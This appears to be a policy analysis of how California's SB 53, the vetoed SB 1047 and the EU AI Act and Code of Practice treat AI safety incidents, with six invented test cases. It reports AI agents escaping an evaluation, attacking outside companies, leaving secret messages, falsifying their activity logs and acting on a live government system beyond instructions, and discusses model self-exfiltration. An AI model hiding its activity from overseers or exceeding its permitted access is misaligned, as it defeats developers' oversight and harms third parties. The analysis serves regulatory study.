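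On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow's conclusion is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident reportable under SB 53.

| Kind of critical safety incident | The facts | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
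| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack by models outside their developer's control, but nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some records of their own activity | Arguable |

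The hack in the second row involved two of the three behaviours on SB 53's list, but it did not meet the definition because the damage was far below the severity threshold.

The fourth kind of incident, deception, deserves more attention than it got. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the episode with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

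SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to deception, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's article said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that covering one's tracks is part of hacking, so a hacking test with the filters off invites deception too. But hiding from the target of an attack is different from hiding from the company running the test.

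The deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together and hid it from their developer, which seems like decent evidence that agents could carry out a more damaging attack without human supervision. But the agents were trying to get test answers, and nobody has shown that they could have done a billion dollars of damage. A cautious company would have filed a report, but a court could reasonably side with one that didn't.

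Snow may not have known about the falsified logs, since METR published its report about two weeks after he spoke. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That's true, but it doesn't answer the question about deception. Fischer and Presta (2026) were more cautious in *AI Goes Off Script*, writing at the end of November that no breakout so far had "clearly" met California's bar.

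Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. Under the vetoed bill, a model acting on its own or a critical failure of technical controls could count as a safety incident without any injury, and this episode involved both. The state would still have had to show that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so his claim depends on much the same argument as the one about deception. But under SB 1047's definition, that argument would have applied to the whole escape, not just to the falsified logs. If the argument succeeded, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident.

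Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 in 2024 and is now general counsel at the policy group Encode AI, put more weight on the bill's mandatory audits. METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation had worked. An auditor appointed under SB 1047 would have had to check the company's compliance, and the company could not have excluded its safeguards from the audit.

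Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and those did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The same incident under the EU's rules

Whether OpenAI had to report the hack in the EU depends on whether one follows the AI Act or the Commission's guidelines. Fischer and Presta doubt that the hack fits the Act's definition of "serious incident", because it led to none of the harms named there. The Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes instead that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

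The Code of Practice is much clearer. It specifically mentions cyberattacks and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, so it would have had trouble explaining why an attack by its own models on another company didn't count.

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Because Meta did not sign, it can rely on the Act's narrower definition when its agents gain access to someone else's systems, and argue that it has nothing to report. The Commission would then have to persuade a court that its non-binding guidelines are correct.

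The AI Office promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every commitment into practice. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

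The office used these powers within about ten weeks, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this as their first test. The office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of the Euronews report. The request to Anthropic concerned a recent model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

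Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These duties apply whatever the outcome of an incident, so the Commission can ask whether OpenAI tested its models safely without first establishing that the hack was a "serious incident". California's attorney general can do something similar using a company's published framework, but only if it contains a relevant commitment.

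A request for information is an early step, although some press accounts call this one an investigation, and the Commission has not announced that either company broke the law. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act may not cover one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, because it regulates models that a provider places on the EU market and that model was unreleased. But the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. Excluding the unreleased model also would not free OpenAI from the rules entirely, because the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack too.

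*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, identifies a weakness in both the EU's and California's rules. They don't require an independent investigation after a company reports an incident, or ensure that other developers learn from it. Developers that could suffer the same failure may therefore know only what the first company chose to publish.

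### Two less obvious cases

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

SB 53 was not yet in force, but the case is a good test of its wording. People chose the targets and made the important decisions, which looks like "meaningful" oversight even if it took little of their time. If it is, the campaign falls outside the item on cyberattacks, although the model did most of the work. Even if a court found that six decisions were too few to count, the known harm would be too small for a report, and nobody deceived or injured anyone in the ways the other items require.

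Under the Code, the number of human decisions does not matter. A successful intrusion into a large company or a government agency could well be a serious cybersecurity breach, and Anthropic, as a signatory, would have five days after learning of its model's role to report it. However, the hackers in this campaign may have used a model released before August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to bring those models into line with the Act.

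In the other case, Anthropic had a model fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

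This incident wasn't reportable in California, because it hurt nobody and filling in a form isn't a cyberattack. It probably wasn't reportable in the EU either, because there was no breach. But the model acted outside its instructions on a live government system for months, and a regulator would presumably want to know that. The Code's rules on near misses come closest to covering it, although they set no deadline.

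Anthropic itself told the government about the applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. Hoefer thinks the task force's response may matter more than the applications. The demand covers far more than SB 53, but it is not a statute. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

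Without such a law, the company decides when to report an incident. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised to Australia and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked.

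### Attorneys general turn to older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August without waiting for an incident report, and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

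The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its safety claims are deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine that covers conduct interfering with a community's health, safety or comfort. It has no casualty threshold or list of AI harms, so Bonta can ask a court to address conduct that the state's emergency office considered too minor for a mandatory report. The outcome is also less certain, because judges have little experience applying nuisance law to an experiment inside a software company.

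Fifteen attorneys general from other states, led by Iowa's, had already written to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They warned that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and told it to preserve its records. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could run them safely.

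That last request conflicts with the EU Code, which requires signatories to test realistically for cyber offence using a version of the model with few safeguards. OpenAI couldn't do that for a new model and also comply with the attorneys general's letter. They had a good point about containment, but a permanent halt would leave the company and everyone else unsure what its models can do.

Criminal law has been less useful. The main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta point out that when a model acts on its own, no clearly responsible person has that intention.

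### California reconsiders its definition of an incident

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stronger law. In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, it proposed that the law require developers to watch for serious incidents while they train and evaluate new models, for example a model that hacks into someone's computers or gets hold of confidential data. The company also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules.

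Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that makes AI control systems, who warned that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Few start-ups would pay these costs if the new rules applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53's heavier duties do, but Kimura was concerned that the rules might eventually apply to more companies. He still thought the protections could be necessary.

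On 18 September, Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. The agency was to propose an updated definition of critical safety incidents that included "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covered the ones developers had recently reported. The order also dealt with outside verifiers working inside AI laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) observed in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before.

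The request concerned only the definition of an incident, not the list of catastrophic risks, so attacks that people direct would stay off that list. Even after the change, a developer might also have no duty to report an attempt to use its AI product to create biological weapons if nobody has been hurt. Such an attempt isn't a loss of control, because the model is helping the person who asked. The order's preamble mentions several apparent attempts of this kind.

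Defining the new incidents will be difficult. Models often misbehave in tests, which are partly meant to find such behaviour. If developers had to report every case, the Office of Emergency Services could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss a serious one. The order avoids this problem by pointing to recent examples. A statute could cover cases in which a model accesses an outside party's systems without permission, as happened in most of those examples. That definition would be simple to apply, but it would miss a model that sabotaged safety research without leaving its developer's network.

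GovAI's brief, published the same day as the order, recommends a broader change that would make near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its other proposals include requiring developers to preserve certain data after an incident and having independent investigators examine the serious cases. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This could help with incidents like the Hugging Face hack, since a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to wait for its lawyers before telling anyone.

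*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a longer study from the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November, defends SB 53's basic approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. One co-author, Carnegie's Scott Singer, was a lead writer of the 2025 California Report, where the approach originated, so he is not a detached judge of it. The study treats the law as a first step. It recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and work out how officials should sort incoming reports. It also calls for a response to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems take over the work of developing their successors.

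SB 53's list covers recursive self-improvement only if the model also evades control, but California's government now treats it as a priority. The state's recommendations, which the Governor released on 18 November, include a power to cap the development and use of self-improving systems. The state would also set baseline safety standards instead of letting each company choose its own. Developers would have to undergo independent testing, report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

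Turning these recommendations into law will fall mostly to other people. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the 85-page report. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom planned another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. A proposal from Senator Jerry McNerney would set safety standards and require evaluations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has called the report "a starting point" and promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, but he hasn't said what that would include.

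### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely copy California's definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta describe the wording as essentially the same. Both laws shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. New York's legislature had first passed a version with its own term, "critical harm", and a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Both new laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. A developer whose agents then broke into another company without hurting anyone probably wouldn't have to report it in either state. In its October report on the three states, AEI supports mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

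## Six test cases compared across the California and EU texts

None of the 2026 incidents came near California's severity thresholds, so they tested only part of these texts. The six invented cases below test more. "SB 1047" means the final version of the bill, which Newsom vetoed, and the EU column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice.

The two questions in each case are whether the developer had to assess that kind of risk beforehand and whether it must report the event afterwards. The answers often differ, because a serious risk may have caused little harm so far.

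Except in case 6, the model is general-purpose and above every compute threshold. Its developer earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the Code. The harm meets any location requirement in either text, and none of the dangerous information was already public.

| Case | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People attack a power grid using a model's instructions; $700 million of damage | Assess; report within 72 hours | No duty to assess attacks that people direct; no report | Assess; report within 2 or 5 days |
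| 2. Expert-level help with a pathogen; 30 dead, 25 seriously injured | Assess; report within 72 hours if this is "mass casualties" (likely) | Assess; report within 15 days if deaths and injuries add up (likely) | Assess; report within 10 days |
| 3. An unsupervised agent commits sixty thefts; $1.2 billion | Assess; report within 72 hours | Assess; report only if this is a "single incident" (doubtful) | Probably assess; report within 5 or 15 days |
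| 4. A model copies its weights out; nobody hurt | Assess what it might do next; report within 72 hours (likely) | Assess what it might do next; report only if it deceived its developer in a way that shows more risk | Assess; report within 5 days |
| 5. A manipulation campaign sways an election | Probably neither | Neither | Assess; report only if the campaign broke a law protecting rights |
| 6a. Case 2 with a biology model, 10^24 operations | Neither | Neither | Neither |
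| 6b. Case 2 with a general model, 5 × 10^25 operations | Neither | Neither, though the developer may report voluntarily | Assess; report within 10 days |

### Case 1: people attack a power grid

SB 1047 covers this case most clearly. Its item on critical infrastructure covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting, a cyberattack", and $700 million is well over the bill's $500 million threshold. At 3% annual inflation, the California Legislature's inflation rule would have raised the threshold above $700 million at the twelfth yearly adjustment. The developer would have had to report the attack as "unauthorized use" of its model to enable a critical harm. It might have replied that a paying customer's use was authorized, but its terms of service almost certainly forbid attacking power grids.

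SB 53 does not cover this case, for two reasons. The damage is less than $1 billion, and the law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Because of the second requirement, the same attack would not count even if it caused $5 billion in damage. If the attackers had jailbroken the model, the state could argue that the model had evaded its developer's control, but the $700 million in damage would still be too low.

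The gap in assessment may be smaller in practice than it looks. The developer still has to consider whether its model could attack a grid by itself, and testing for that would also show a good deal about how the model could help a person attack one. The developer can skip the case of a model that is poor at running an attack alone but very good at explaining how to do it.

The EU Code requires the developer to assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", with critical infrastructure as an example. The deadline for reporting an attack depends on whether the disruption was "serious and irreversible". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets those words for high-risk AI systems. It expressly leaves out general-purpose models, but the definition of a serious incident is the same. Its examples of irreversible disruption include a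 power substation that would take years to replace. The developer has two days to report an attack that destroyed equipment like that, and five days otherwise. Under the draft, companies that can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should file an initial report within the two days.

A company that had not signed the Code could also argue that no serious incident had occurred. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", and a model that gave a hacker exactly what he asked for has not obviously malfunctioned. This is harder to argue under the draft, because an incident can result from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and hacking is highly foreseeable.

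### Case 2: thirty dead and twenty-five injured

All three texts would have required the developer to assess this risk beforehand. The exact number of victims matters only for the report.

SB 53's threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The 30 deaths and 25 injuries in this case pass it only if they are added together. Adding them is the more natural reading, because each of the 55 people either died or suffered a serious injury. Johnson's CalMatters summary of the bill, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, also combines them. An analysis for the California Legislature mentions only "more than 50 deaths", but that must be shorthand, since the statute mentions injuries too. It would be strange to read "injury" as excluding illness, as a defence lawyer might, in a law about biological weapons, which mostly hurt people by making them ill.

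The end of the same sentence is less clear. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) divided the definition into part (a), on people, and part (b), on property, with the words "arising from a single incident" following (b). If those words applied only to property, the 55 victims could come from separate attacks. But the three listed behaviours depend on the same phrase, so they would not apply to deaths either. A chatbot that contributed to 51 unrelated suicides would then pose a catastrophic risk. A court would probably apply the phrase to both parts, because otherwise the list would have no effect in the deadliest cases. The way the pathogen spread could then matter. One release that killed people over several months is still naturally a single incident, but releases in two cities a week apart might be two.

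Lawyers could also disagree about what happens below the threshold. The relevant kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which sets no minimum number of casualties. If the pathogen had killed 12 people, the state could argue that the risk had materialized on a smaller scale. The text seems closer to a stricter reading, under which a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when casualties exceed 50. That reading is worse for public health, because officials would want to hear from the developer when an outbreak has killed 12 people. Once the threshold is passed and the disease is still spreading, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

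SB 1047's item on weapons required "mass casualties" without giving a number, and a court would very likely have accepted 55 as enough. If it had not, the residual clause could hardly have helped, because an unlisted harm also had to be of comparable severity.

In the EU, a single death is enough to require a report, and the developer has ten days to submit it after learning that its model was involved. If more people die later, the developer reports those deaths in updates.

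### Case 3: sixty thefts of $20 million

An AI agent steals $20 million sixty times without human supervision. SB 53 lists unsupervised theft by an AI, and the combined loss of $1.2 billion exceeds its $1 billion threshold, but the loss must arise from a "single incident". Each theft is 2% of the required amount. Legislators removed wording that would have allowed losses across a whole scheme to be combined, which makes it difficult for the state to argue that the sixty thefts were one incident.

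The thefts could still count as a single incident, depending on the facts. Many judges would see one incident if the agent found one flaw in one payment system and emptied sixty accounts over a weekend. Few would if it robbed sixty companies over six months, using a different trick each time. However the thefts are counted, the developer has to assess the risk of unsupervised theft beforehand, but only theft that could exceed $1 billion in one incident. An agent that can repeatedly steal $20 million might not be able to steal that much in one incident, since banks check larger transfers more closely.

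SB 1047 required at least $500 million of damage from a model "engaging in conduct" with limited human oversight. The 25th theft would have brought the total to that figure. A developer could have made two weak arguments against adding up the thefts. The first is that the bill's item on infrastructure referred to a "series of cyberattacks" and the item on a model's own conduct did not, so perhaps legislators meant to add up only cyberattacks. But "conduct" can easily describe sixty acts. The second is that the threshold referred to "damage", and stolen money is lost rather than damaged, though the item expressly included conduct that results in "property loss".

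The thefts fit poorly into the EU's four specified risks. There was no loss of control if the agent's owner told it to steal and could stop it at any time. Cyber offence covers the case if the agent hacked its way in, but not if it sent false invoices. Harmful manipulation has to target large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". An accounts clerk probably doesn't qualify, though someone who can approve a $20 million payment is arguably a high-stakes decision-maker.

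A signatory would still have trouble leaving this risk out. Samwald and colleagues included economic security among the examples that signatories must draw upon. They also listed "lawlessness" as a possible source of systemic risk. An agent that steals sixty times is lawless in their sense, because it tends to act without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in its position would have.

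Afterwards the developer must report serious harm to property within 15 days, or a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The European Commission's draft guidance seems to be written for machines and buildings, because its criteria include whether damaged property still works and a minimum of 5% of the purchase price. The first criterion fits stolen money poorly, since the money can still be spent. But the permanence of the loss and its effect on people's livelihoods also count under the draft, and $20 million should qualify on its own. The Code lets a company put several similar incidents into one report, so in the EU, whether this counts as one incident or sixty mostly affects the paperwork.

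### Case 4: a model copies itself out

No text treats a model's escape as a disaster in itself. A developer under either California text would have to consider in advance what an escaped model might do. SB 53 covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if the resulting harm could be severe enough. A large developer's framework must also cover models that get around oversight inside the company.

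The texts differ sharply in how they treat what happens after the escape. SB 1047 named "escape of the model weights" as a way an incident could occur, and required a report if the escape demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The developer could plausibly have said that the risk had not increased if engineers found the copy on an empty server and deleted it within the hour, but not if the copy was still running somewhere.

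Because nobody was hurt, SB 53 could require a report only if the model deceived its developer. If the model disguised the transfer as a routine backup, it used "deceptive techniques", and the state could argue that this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If it used a connection that someone had left open, there was no deception and nothing to report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener now considers the law's narrowing a mistake.

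An employee or outside researcher who noticed the escape could tell the state anyway. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But the form has to cover why the event qualifies, and this escape may not qualify.

The EU Code's five-day deadline explicitly covers a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The Code also classes a model that does this as an insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees.

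A developer that had not signed the Code could point to the Act's narrower list, since nobody died, the power stayed on and no property suffered serious harm. The European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", so an incident involving an unreleased model can count, but one of the Act's harms still has to occur. Some companies report in doubtful cases. OpenAI did so after its agents took over a German wiki, an event that Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found hard to fit into the Act's definition. The Code makes reporting easier by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

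### Case 5: a campaign sways an election

Suppose a political group uses a model to hold millions of personalised conversations with voters, many of them deceptive, and its candidate narrowly wins.

SB 53 doesn't cover the use of a model to lie to voters, even if the model runs the whole campaign by itself. Lying to voters isn't on the law's list of crimes, and an election result is neither a casualty nor a property loss.

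The state would have had a slim chance of bringing this case under SB 1047's residual clause, which covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It could have argued that a stolen election threatens public security, since the winner may control the police. But a stolen election is hard to compare with mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and a court would have hesitated to treat political persuasion as a safety hazard when the First Amendment protects most of it.

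The EU Code requires signatories to assess this risk as harmful manipulation, "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The same item mentions damage to democratic processes. "Distortion" is hard to apply here because ordinary campaigns also target voters and try to change their minds, and the item covers distortion through persuasion as well as deception. If a model told each voter only true things, chosen to match that voter's fears, it would be difficult to decide whether this counted as distortion.

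Yet the developer may have nothing to report after the election. None of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident is about elections. The closest is an infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". The campaign might have infringed one, for instance by using data on people's political opinions without a legal basis. Under the draft guidance, this part of the definition covers only significant interference with rights on a large scale, but a campaign that reached millions of voters would meet that threshold. If the group had collected all its data lawfully, the Code would not clearly require the developer to report the manipulation of the election, even though it would have required the developer to plan for it.

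(If the campaign did break such a law, the developer would have to report it even if nobody could show that it changed the result.)

### Case 6: the same pathogen, smaller models

In the first version, the help comes from a model trained with 10^24 operations on biological data only. None of the texts covers it, but the reasons differ between texts.

SB 1047 would have excluded this model because of its size and cost, not its specialisation, since the bill applied to any kind of AI model. At the speed in the European Commission's H100 example, 10^24 operations take about 560,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1 million at $2 an hour, which is far below the bill's $100 million threshold. SB 53 excludes the model on two grounds, because it is far below 10^26 operations and because it is not a foundation model "designed for generality of output". In the EU, the Commission's text of Article 3 reserves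 the term "general-purpose AI model" for one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission can designate smaller models, but they must still be general-purpose, so it could not designate this one.

In the second version, the model is general-purpose and was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's threshold and five times the EU's. The same 30 people die. The developer must report their deaths to the AI Office within ten days but does not have to report them to California. If the developer has also trained a larger model, SB 53 encourages but does not require it to report incidents involving its smaller foundation models.

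SB 1047 could have covered this model only if the developer had spent the 5 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. That would have passed the bill's separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. At the same prices, it would have cost around $56 million, well above the $10 million the bill required.

The European answer is not quite automatic either, because the provider might have persuaded the Commission before the attack that its model posed no systemic risk. The provider would then have had no duty under these rules to assess the model for weapons risks or report the deaths.

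### What the texts share and where they part

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU Act and Code | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Creating or using a weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents | 2, 6 |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | On any target | Large-scale and sophisticated | 1 |
| Attacks that people direct | If the model gives precise instructions | Not covered | Covered | 1 |
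| Loss of control | Escape is reportable | Listed behaviour, reportable only with injury or deception | Specified risk, escape reportable | 4 |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Specified risk | 5 |
| Fundamental rights | Not listed | Not listed | Part of the definition | 5 |
| Severity threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | None | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
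| Unnamed harms | Residual clause | None | Open definition | 3, 5 |

The three texts agree most closely on CBRN weapons, the only subject on which all of them clearly cover a person who uses a model and stays in charge throughout. The EU's Code also covers laboratory accidents. SB 53 probably doesn't, since the laboratory would not be making a weapon, and under SB 1047 the state would have needed the residual clause to cover such accidents.

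The three texts agree on cyberattacks only when a model acts by itself. All three would cover a model that attacked a power grid without supervision and caused $1.2 billion of damage. If a person directed the attack, SB 53 would not cover it. All three texts also address loss of control, but only the two laws in force list it among the risks to assess. SB 1047 covered it through crimes committed by a model and through its definition of an incident.

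If California lowered SB 53's compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 and changed nothing else, only case 6b would come out differently. If the EU instead raised its threshold to 10^26, its law would not cover case 6b either, unless the Commission designated the model individually.

Suppose California kept its compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced its three listed behaviours with the EU's four risks. The developer in case 1 would have to assess attacks that people direct, but it still wouldn't have to report this one, because $700 million is below the law's $1 billion threshold. Case 5 would hardly change. SB 53 would name manipulation, but an election swayed without physical harm would never reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. A legislator who wanted the law to cover election manipulation would therefore have to change both the list and the severity threshold.

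The outcome for the sixty thefts depends on the words "single incident" in the severity threshold, while the outcome for the escaped model depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 already lists evading control as a danger, so adding to its list of harms would not make the escape reportable, and neither would covering more models.

The biology model in case 6a is the kind of small, specialised model that Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 1047. No reduction in the compute threshold would bring it under either law in force, because both apply only to general-purpose models.
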